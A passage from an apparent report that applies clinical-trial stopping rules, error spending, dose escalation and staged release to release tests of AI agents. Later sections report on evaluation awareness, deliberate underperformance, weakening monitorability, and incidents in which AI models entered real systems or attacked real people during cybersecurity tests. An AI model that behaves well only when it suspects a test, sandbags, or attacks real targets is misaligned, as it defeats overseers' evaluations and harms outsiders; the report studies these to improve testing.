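If the invented agent fails its test, the company will repair it and repeat the test with new tasks. The criterion sets no limit on the number of attempts, and each attempt gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass by luck. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they analyze the data before a trial is complete, which is called an interim look. Statisticians have worked out how strong the evidence must be at each look to justify stopping the trial.

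### Why extra looks produce false positives

Researchers in a typical trial assign patients at random to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. They divide the difference between the two groups' results by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance, and call the answer *z*. If the treatment has no effect, *z* falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials. By convention, researchers accept this risk of a false positive and call any result beyond those limits significant.

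The 5% false positive rate holds only if researchers analyse the data once. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, they will get a false positive in about 14% of trials of a useless treatment. With ten looks, the figure is 19%. Five looks at separate groups of patients would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Five looks within a single trial give a lower figure because each later look includes the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

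*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial in which both treatments worked for 30% of patients. With 142 patients in each group, the difference between the treatments was not statistically significant. With 143 in each group, it was just significant, because the treatment had worked for 45 patients in one group and 29 in the other. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but it was no longer significant because the groups were much larger. Researchers who stopped the trial at 143 patients per group would have reported a benefit that did not exist.

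### Three stopping boundaries

According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, Abraham Wald described a method of repeated testing in 1945, and manufacturers used it to check quality during the Second World War, testing until the answer was clear one way or the other. The method never became common in medicine, probably because a trial might never end if the true effect lay between the two answers.

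Later statisticians fixed the number of looks in advance and set a stopping boundary for each look, the strength of evidence at which the trial stops. The table gives three well-known boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced looks and a total false positive risk of about 5%. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a *z* at least this extreme in either direction if the treatment makes no difference.

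| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.0084) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. This makes it the easiest of the three to cross early, but it also makes the final threshold stricter. A final p-value of 0.03 would be significant in an ordinary trial but not under Pocock's rule.

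O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts very high and falls. At look *k* of five, it equals

2.04 × √(5/*k*),

which gives 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that this amounts to a single fixed limit on the total difference accumulated so far. Early in a trial, only an enormous effect can produce that total. Ciolino and colleagues call this boundary perhaps the most intuitive, because it demands most when researchers know least and leaves the final test almost unchanged.

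The Haybittle–Peto rule allows a trial to stop early only if the p-value at an interim look is below 0.001, and then uses the ordinary 0.05 threshold at the end. This raises the total risk of a false positive slightly above 5%, but researchers usually ignore the difference because so few useless treatments reach 0.001. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* reports simulations in which adding the rule at two interim looks raised the false positive rate from 2.24% to 2.25%.

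### Spending the error allowance

All three boundaries assume that researchers know when they will look. In practice, patients join more slowly than expected, or the people reviewing the data can only meet in March. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the 5% as an allowance that researchers spend over the course of the trial. Before it starts, they choose how much they may have spent by the time they have collected any given share of the data, *t*. One common choice, which closely imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, is

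2[1 − Φ(1.96/√*t*)],

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Halfway through the trial, the researchers have spent 0.56% of the 5%. If they look at 53% of the data instead, they have spent 0.71% and adjust the later boundaries so that the total is still 5%. A version that imitates Pocock's boundary spends 3.1% by the halfway point. Either way, the timing must not depend on the results. Researchers who add a look because *z* is close to the boundary are back to fishing for a good moment.

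Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial that used this method. Doctors tested whether adding mechanical removal of the clot from the brain to the usual care reduced disability after a stroke. Their plan allowed them to stop after a quarter of the patients if the p-value was below 0.0125. After 174 of the planned 690 patients it was 0.004, so they stopped enrolling. Another 47 patients had already joined, and including them hardly changed the estimated benefit.

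Regulators expect researchers to settle all this before the trial begins. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is a draft of international guidance by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules between countries. It covers trials that can change in planned ways as results come in, including by stopping early. Researchers should specify in advance the number and timing of interim looks, the rule for acting on them and the method of analysis, and should justify choosing this kind of trial. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies objected to the last requirement because it seems to mean more work than an ordinary trial would. The FDA lists the draft as "not for implementation".

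### Stopping when success is unlikely

Researchers may also stop a trial because it has little chance of showing a benefit, which they call stopping for futility. They often use conditional power, the probability that the finished trial will be significant given the data so far. Let θ be the average final *z* that a whole trial would produce if the treatment had some assumed effect. In a trial without other interim tests, conditional power is then about

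Φ[(*z*√*t* + θ(1 − *t*) − 1.96)/√(1 − *t*)].

The term *z*√*t* is the evidence the trial has accumulated so far, and θ(1 − *t*) is what the remaining patients should add on average. Dividing by √(1 − *t*) accounts for chance variation in their results.

Suppose that halfway through a trial *z* is only 0.5. If the remaining patients continue the trend, conditional power is 4%. If the treatment has no effect, it is 1%. If the treatment has the effect the researchers originally hoped for, which gave the whole trial an 80% chance of success, conditional power is still 39%. Ciolino and colleagues report that researchers typically treat a trial as futile when conditional power is below a threshold of 10% to 20%, so this trial is futile under the first two assumptions but worth continuing under the third. Researchers have to choose the assumption beforehand because someone who wants to keep the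 trial going can always pick the hopeful one.

The choice of boundary can also determine whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied different stopping rules to the data from a finished trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It used the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups got worse or died, with lower numbers favouring the new treatment. With a rule like O'Brien and Fleming's, the ratio at the second look was 0.87, just below the futility limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued. With a rule like Pocock's, the ratio was 0.88, above the limit of 0.85, so the trial would have stopped. The Pocock version also needed 838 patients instead of 702. Both rules are respectable, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the data could have obtained either result.

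The FDA generally recommends non-binding futility rules, which researchers may override if other evidence, such as safety data, supports continuing. Overriding the rule doesn't raise the risk of a false positive, because the boundary for benefit is calculated as if the trial would not stop for futility. SHINE, a trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke, had a non-binding futility rule. Its researchers stopped the trial at the fourth interim look, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. About a fifth of patients in each group had done well.

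The same reasoning shows where an AI company can be flexible. The company most wants to avoid releasing an unsafe model. Managers can hold back a model that has passed its test without making that error more likely, but releasing one that has failed would make it more likely. In the invented company's test, conditional power falls to zero at the first serious unauthorised action. The company can stop the test there and start repairs, although running the remaining tasks would show whether the agent does this often.

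### Less evidence to stop for harm

Researchers may also stop a trial because patients on the new treatment are doing worse than the others, and they usually need less evidence to do this than to stop for benefit. If they stop for benefit, they have to convince doctors to change what they prescribe, and they give up the chance to learn about side effects that appear later. To stop for harm, they only need to conclude that the treatment probably won't help and may injure people. If they are wrong to stop, they lose a treatment that nobody had yet shown to work, but volunteers are injured if they wrongly continue. Ciolino and colleagues add that the amount of harm researchers should tolerate depends on the likely benefit, so no single limit suits every trial.

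The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why a boundary for harm matters even when everyone expects a benefit. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed these beats. The trial began in 1987 to test whether this prevented sudden deaths. The main comparison included only patients whose extra beats responded to a drug. The planners first intended to test only for benefit, but the monitoring committee had them add a boundary for harm.

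The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as intended, but in 1989 an interim look showed that more patients were dying on two of them, encainide and flecainide, than on a placebo, and the researchers stopped giving those two. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, after more deaths in the group taking it.

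The difference in deaths corresponds to a *z* of about 4. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires 4.56 to stop at the first of five looks. A rule that strict makes sense for a claim of benefit, but here it would have kept patients on the drugs until another look.

A much smaller trial had already produced a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a test of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats, in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. Within six weeks, nine of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with one of the 47 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide worked against irregular heartbeats and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, long after CAST.

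An AI company can make the same mistake if it counts only what its safeguards are supposed to improve. Training might halve how often the invented agent triggers permissions warnings because the agent has found routes that don't trigger them, so the company has to look for break-ins as well as warnings. Its two criteria already reflect the difference between the boundaries, since a single attempted break-in halts the agent, while release requires a clean run of 3,000 tasks.

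### What early stopping does to the estimate

A good boundary keeps false positives rare, but a trial that stops early for benefit will still tend to exaggerate the benefit. In some trials, chance makes the treatment look better than it is, and those trials are the most likely to cross the boundary. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a large study of this problem, describes this as stopping at a "random high".

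*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel, Montori and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of that study, which compared 91 trials that had stopped early with completed trials on the same 63 medical questions. On average, the relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times the relative risk in the completed trials. For example, if the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk of a heart attack by 20%, a typical trial that stopped early would have shown a cut of about 43%.

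The gap was just as large when the stopped trials had used a formal stopping rule. It was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Bassler and colleagues found that for 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

The statisticians Berry, Carlin and Connor replied that early stopping does not substantially bias estimates of how well treatments work. (Berry and Connor worked for a company that designs adaptive trials.) An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. Many identical trials test a treatment that reduces risk by 20%. Halfway through, half of the trials show a 30% reduction and stop, while the others show 10% and continue. In their second half, the continuing trials show the true 20% on average, so their overall result is 15%. The stopped trials therefore show twice the benefit of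 the completed ones. But the completed trials are twice as large, so weighting each trial by its size gives an average of (30 + 2 × 15)/3, or 20%.

Comparing stopped trials with completed ones therefore makes the exaggeration look worse than it is, because some of the completed trials had unluckily poor results halfway through and now understate the benefit. A reviewer who excluded every stopped trial would get an estimate that was too low. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, investigated this problem because some researchers had called early stopping an important source of bias in reviews. However, many of the completed trials in the real comparison may have had no interim looks, so this effect cannot explain the whole gap. It is also little reassurance to someone whose only evidence is a single trial that stopped early.

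Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known true effects, so they could directly measure how much stopping early exaggerates a treatment's benefit. They modelled the trials on a typical small trial with one interim look and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. About 4.7% stopped early. In these trials, the treatment appeared to cut risk by a median of 54.8%, while the true median was 38.6%. Fewer than 1% of the treatments in the stopped trials were harmful, so these trials usually identified treatments that worked but overstated their benefit. In large simulated trials that stopped early, the typical overestimate was only 2.3 percentage points. Trials of any kind needed about 250 events to keep the typical overestimate below five points.

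A release team needs to know how large the risk is, so this kind of error matters more to it than to a researcher who only wants to know whether a drug works. If the team ends a test early because the results look good, it should expect the true rate of dangerous actions to be higher than the rate it has seen. The FDA is also concerned that a drug trial that stops early leaves less evidence about safety. It expects researchers to schedule their first look at the results for after they have followed enough patients for long enough. An AI company that ends its test of a coding agent after a week of good results learns little about what the agent does in the third month of a project.

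### Retesting until the model passes

A developer who tests a model, fixes it and tests it again until it passes makes the same error as a researcher who keeps analyzing the data until *z* exceeds 1.96. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test, and the fixes don't make it any safer. It fails five independent tests in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least one. The developer also discards more information, because the researcher's fifth analysis still includes the first patients, while the result of a fifth test with new tasks usually replaces the four earlier failures.

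The invented company has a stricter test, which requires an agent to complete 3,000 tasks without a serious unauthorised action. An agent that takes such an action in exactly 1 in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing. If the company allows five attempts and the repairs between them don't lower that rate, the agent's chance of passing at least once rises to 22.5%.

Using Lan and DeMets's idea of an allowance, the company could use half of its 5% on the first attempt, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. However often it repeated the test, the total would never exceed 5%. The first attempt would need about 3,690 tasks without a serious unauthorised action, the second 4,380 and the third 5,070. Each attempt would need about 690 more tasks than the last, which gives the team a reason to repair the agent properly before trying again.

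A repaired agent is a new agent, and the repair may have worked, but a pass on the second test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 100 agents have each failed once, and repairs make 30 of them safe. If a safe agent passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, then 27 safe agents and 14 unsafe ones will pass the second test, so about a third of those that pass are still unsafe. The team can improve these odds by finding out why the agent failed and showing that the repair removed the cause. It should also avoid retesting with tasks that closely resemble the ones it used for the repair, because an agent trained on those may pass without having become safer elsewhere.

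Anyone relying on a result needs to know how many attempts came before it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. An AI company could similarly publish every attempt at a release test, including abandoned ones, alongside the passing result.

### One volunteer first

In the first trials of a drug in humans, researchers also limit how many people a mistake can harm. They start with a low dose in a few people and raise it in steps, a procedure called dose escalation. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next three receive a higher dose. If one has a serious reaction, three more receive the same dose, and the researchers raise the dose only if none of those three has one.

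If a dose causes a serious reaction in a proportion *p* of patients, it passes this test with probability

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

For *p* = 30%, that is 49%, so a dose that seriously harms almost a third of patients has about an even chance of passing. Testing in small stages can limit the damage from a common harm but will usually miss a rare one.

In March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and gave two others a placebo. The dose was 500 times lower, relative to body weight, than one that monkeys had tolerated. Staff gave the men their infusions about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms appeared roughly an hour after an infusion, when most of the men had already received theirs. All six men given the antibody had a violent immune reaction, and their organs began to fail.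 They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The researchers had used the monkeys to choose a safe dose, but later work found that the human immune cells that caused the reaction respond to the antibody in a way the monkeys' cells do not. If they had given the antibody to one man and waited a day, they would probably have injured one person instead of six. European regulators later advised researchers to base the first dose of such risky drugs on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans, and to treat one volunteer before the rest.

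Waiting helps only if somebody acts on what happens. In 2016, researchers in Rennes, France, were giving a group of volunteers daily doses of the drug BIA 10-2474. Earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious trouble. One man in this group went into hospital on a Sunday evening, and the staff gave the others their next dose on Monday morning. The man died, and several of the others suffered neurological injuries.

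### Staged release and its limits

Releasing a model in stages resembles dose escalation if the company pauses to examine the logs before each stage. In this report's hypothetical example, 300 employees already have the agent, so the next stage might be a few dozen customers.

The early stages should limit what the agent can do as well as how many people use it. The disaster in London involved only six men, but the antibody was too strong for humans and the staff gave it too quickly. Similarly, an agent with unrestricted network access can do great damage from a single customer's account. Besides the planned list of approved sites, the company could require a person to confirm risky actions. If the company relaxes several limits at once and something goes wrong, it may not know which change was responsible.

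The pause has to be long enough for problems to appear, and the company has to use its central switch as soon as the first user reports one. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing among 300 employees, but it would affect about 20 of the 20,000 customers.

Trials also have a control group, which a release normally lacks. CAST's researchers could blame the drugs because far fewer people were dying on the placebo. If five customers of the invented company report strange logins in a month, nobody knows how many would have reported them without the agent. The company could give a randomly chosen half of the early customers the new agent and the other half an older version. The comparison would help with common problems such as deleted files, but serious break-ins should be so rare that both groups would probably have none.

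For the same reason, an AI company can't simply copy a trial's boundaries. Liu and Garrison's 250 events are heart attacks and similar outcomes, which researchers expect to see in a large trial. A company can't wait for even two break-ins at hospitals, so it has to halt on earlier signs, such as a failed attempt, and accept that some halts will turn out to be unnecessary. These signs can also mislead, as the suppression of irregular heartbeats did in CAST.

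Patients in a trial meet fixed entry conditions and take the same drug from the first look to the last. In a staged release, the customers and the agent change between stages. A spending rule assumes that all the data are about one treatment, so after a major update the company can't simply add the new logs to the old ones. It has to decide which earlier results still apply and repeat the tests the update could have affected.

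The men in the London trial had signed consent forms and were in a hospital when they fell ill. The owner of a server that the invented agent breaks into may not know that a trial is happening. A smaller first stage doesn't solve this, because it limits how many customers use the agent but not how many outsiders the agent can reach. During the early stages, the company could let the agent connect only to systems whose owners have agreed to take part and know whom to call if something goes wrong.

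## Judging whether a criterion has been met

A stopping rule works only if the people applying it can tell whether a result has met it, and with advanced AI they often can't. When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it.

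### Finding an ability and ruling it out

If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network even once, its testers have found a dangerous ability. If it never does, someone with more time or better tools might still get it to succeed. In practice, to rule the ability out, testers have to show that they tried hard enough to have found it.

Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. Passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, presumably because answering questions is easier than laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

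When results are this unclear, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The invented company places it on the people who want to release the agent, who must show that the rate of serious unauthorised actions is below 1 in 1,000 tasks. It could instead have required the people who want to hold the agent back to show, with the same 95% confidence, that the rate is above 1 in 1,000. They would then need to see at least seven such actions in 3,000 tasks, because an agent exactly at the limit takes three on average and has an 8% chance of taking six or more, but only a 3% chance of taking seven or more.

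| Serious unauthorised actions in 3,000 tasks (invented) | What the result shows | If the burden is on release | If the burden is on holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below the limit | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Neither | Hold | Pass |
| 7 or more | The rate is above the limit | Hold | Hold |

An agent with twice the permitted rate would pass the company's test about 0.25% of the time, compared with about 61% if the burden of proof were reversed. But the company's test is also more likely to fail safe agents. An agent that takes a serious unauthorised action only once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of failing.

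Anthropic recently had a result in the middle row. Its policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. A model meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) There would have been less room for disagreement if the policy had said what to do when the estimate is 1.9 but the range includes 2.

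Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross a higher biology threshold, but asks what number would have counted as crossing it. In one exercise, most participants said they could not have finished the task in time without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless Anthropic has said beforehand which of these measures counts, it can use the results to argue either that the model crossed the threshold or that it did not.

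### What a clean test proves

The invented company's figure of 3,000 tasks comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes a serious unauthorised action in any one task. If the tasks are independent, the probability of a clean run of *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

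Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A run of 300 tasks with no failures puts the failure rate below about 1 in 100, and a run of 3,000 with no failures puts it below about 1 in 1,000.

If the company wants to allow one failure, it needs a longer test. The probability of at most one failure is about e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.74. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that means about 4,740 tasks. The longer test is fairer to safe agents, because the agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%, while an agent at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time. But the company has to choose the longer test before it starts. If it planned 3,000 tasks and added 1,740 only after seeing a failure, an agent at the limit would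 have a 7.6% chance of passing, because the extension gives it a second chance to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d*, a clean test puts the rate below 3/(*dn*). Testers who notice half of the serious unauthorised actions need 6,000 clean tasks to reach the same limit.

Anthropic had trouble noticing failures in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This is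 only partly reassuring, because a search that catches each incident half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

A company can measure *d* by planting known failures in the logs. The invented company could stage 100 serious unauthorised actions, mix them with ordinary records and count how many its two testers catch. This takes time, and staged actions may be easier to spot than real ones.

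### Independent runs and realistic tasks

Running the same task repeatedly is a quick way to reach 3,000 runs, but the repeats are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. If the invented company ran 300 different tasks ten times each, and the agent behaved the same way on every repeat, the company would have only 300 independent results and a bound of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

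The test tasks also have to resemble real use. Suppose the company's test leaves out a kind of work that makes up 1% of what customers will ask for, and the agent takes a serious unauthorised action in half of those cases. Its true rate is then 5 in 1,000, five times the limit, and adding more tasks of the kinds already in the test would not reveal it.

Even a perfect test of this sort can't show that a very rare harm is rare enough. If 20,000 customers each gave the agent one task a day, it would do 7.3 million tasks a year. Keeping the yearly chance of harm below 1% through good behaviour alone would require the agent to cause harm in no more than about one in 730 million tasks. The company would need more than two billion tasks without harm to show that. Barrett and colleagues note that moving from everyday reliability to aviation-level reliability takes a massive increase in rigour and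 evidence. The company has to rely on its other safeguards for the rest of its case.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, which METR uses to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix failures unrelated to ability, before running the main set. It also checks whether the model had enough computing budget and whether the model cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

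If the testers skip this work, more runs won't help. A model without a tool it needs can fail 3,000 times in a row, and a customer can supply the tool the day after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that added tools and structure were still a key factor in what the best systems could do, according to the trade association techUK. But *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a score on narrow tasks in a sandbox can overstate a model's real-world ability as easily as understate it.

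A model may also underperform on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that both steps made METR more confident in its measurements. But the review depends on the reasoning being informative, and the checklist depends on the developer's answers being right. AISI warned in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so testers may be less able to rely on written reasoning in future.

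### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, is saturated when its scores no longer separate models of different ability. If a model completes nearly every task, its score shows only the minimum ability it has. A company whose threshold is higher than that minimum cannot tell from the benchmark whether the model has crossed it.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure to have run into this problem. It is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while the estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%. By March, METR (2026) was warning that its results depended more on its method of analysis as models mastered the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with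 less effect on earlier ones. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the work that matters most for AI research has no answer a computer can check, so people have to judge it. One of METR's tests required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A clear failure like that is informative, but experts have to spend time scoring it.

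Outside analysts disagree with METR less about the trend in time horizons than about their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then mean anything from 7 to 37 hours. Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. At that pace, growth by a factor of 2.3 takes nearly five months, so two careful analysts could disagree by that long about when a model crossed a threshold.

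*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) notes that equal multiples of task length can represent unequal gains in ability. Models progressed much more easily from three-minute tasks to half-hour ones than from half-hour tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. A company that sets a threshold at ten times the task length its current model can handle may therefore get far more or far less warning than it expects.

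Researchers can still learn from a saturated benchmark by reading how a model solved the tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the problem of estimating a new model's ability by comparing its transcripts with those of models whose ability is already known. This is probably most reliable when the new model is about as capable as the known ones, but release teams worry most about models that are much more capable.

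### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the same problem in OpenAI's models.

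A model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. It is more useful to know how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, but there is less evidence about that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Signs of this appeared in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

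Suppose the invented agent recognises 90% of the company's test tasks as tests and always behaves well in those. A clean run of 3,000 tasks then contains only 300 informative ones, which raises the 3/*n* bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The company could run 30,000 tasks to get 3,000 informative ones, but the tasks the agent fails to recognise may be unlike the rest, perhaps shorter or simpler. If the agent recognises every task, a clean run provides no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

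Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

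A model that attacks only when it thinks the target is simulated is still dangerous if it is often wrong, and the models in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents were acting on real systems. A model that believes nothing is real could behave worse in a test than in use, as people do in video games, which would make tests too pessimistic. Even so, if the invented agent uses a stolen login in the test, the company shouldn't excuse it on the grounds that the agent suspected a test.

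AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence. A company that relies on such a test should therefore explain why it trusts a result that shows no misbehavior.

### Acting on an unclear result

One response is to add a safety margin by setting the threshold well below the level the company considers dangerous. The margin has to cover errors in measurement and the model's growth before the next test. If a company tests every six months and a dangerous ability doubles every four months, like the horizons in METR's original plot, the ability will be about 2.8 times greater by the next test, so the company should act at about 35% of the dangerous level. But with a margin, the company will also hold back more safe models. If the invented company tightened its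 limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, it would need 15,000 tasks without a failure, and the agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass only 22% of the time.

A company can also act as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. This avoids an argument about evidence that nobody can settle in time, and it works well when the required safeguards are manageable. Anthropic found its precautions against biological misuse manageable, but doubts that it could meet the requirements for much more capable models on its own. If the threshold calls for a halt, acting early is far more disruptive, and managers will want better evidence. Anthropic also notes that although it could protect its own models while unsure, its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

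Outside testers have less reason to read an unclear result as a pass, but they can judge only what they see. METR had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, so it could test the company's argument but not its measurements. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR expects different terms in future.

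Realistic testing has risks of its own. AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. Those protections make the tests safer but may also make them less like real use.

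Evidence from limited use avoids much of this problem because the tasks are real. In the invented example, 300 employees giving the agent one task a day for two months would have produced about 18,000 tasks. If the tasks were independent, clean records for all of them would show that the rate is below about 1 in 6,000, a stronger result than the planned test can give. But employees may be more careful than customers, and the agent may still mistake some real work for a test. The person who reads the logs has also checked only a sample. If that sample is 5%, or 900 tasks, a clean result shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 300. Reading the other 17,100 records would take staff time but expose nobody to new risk.

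## Who decides, and how changes are recorded

The invented company's board can waive the release criterion, so the criterion works only if the board is willing to refuse waivers. Board members want the product to succeed, and the people asking for a waiver know far more about the agent than the board does. Drug trials have a similar problem, because the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, usually hopes the drug will work. It helps to have outsiders look at the interim results and to have researchers record their plan in public, so that anyone can compare it with what they did.

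### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is an independent group that sees a trial's interim results and advises whether to stop the trial. It usually includes a statistician and at least one doctor who knows the disease. A charter sets out when the committee meets, which data it sees and what would lead it to recommend stopping.

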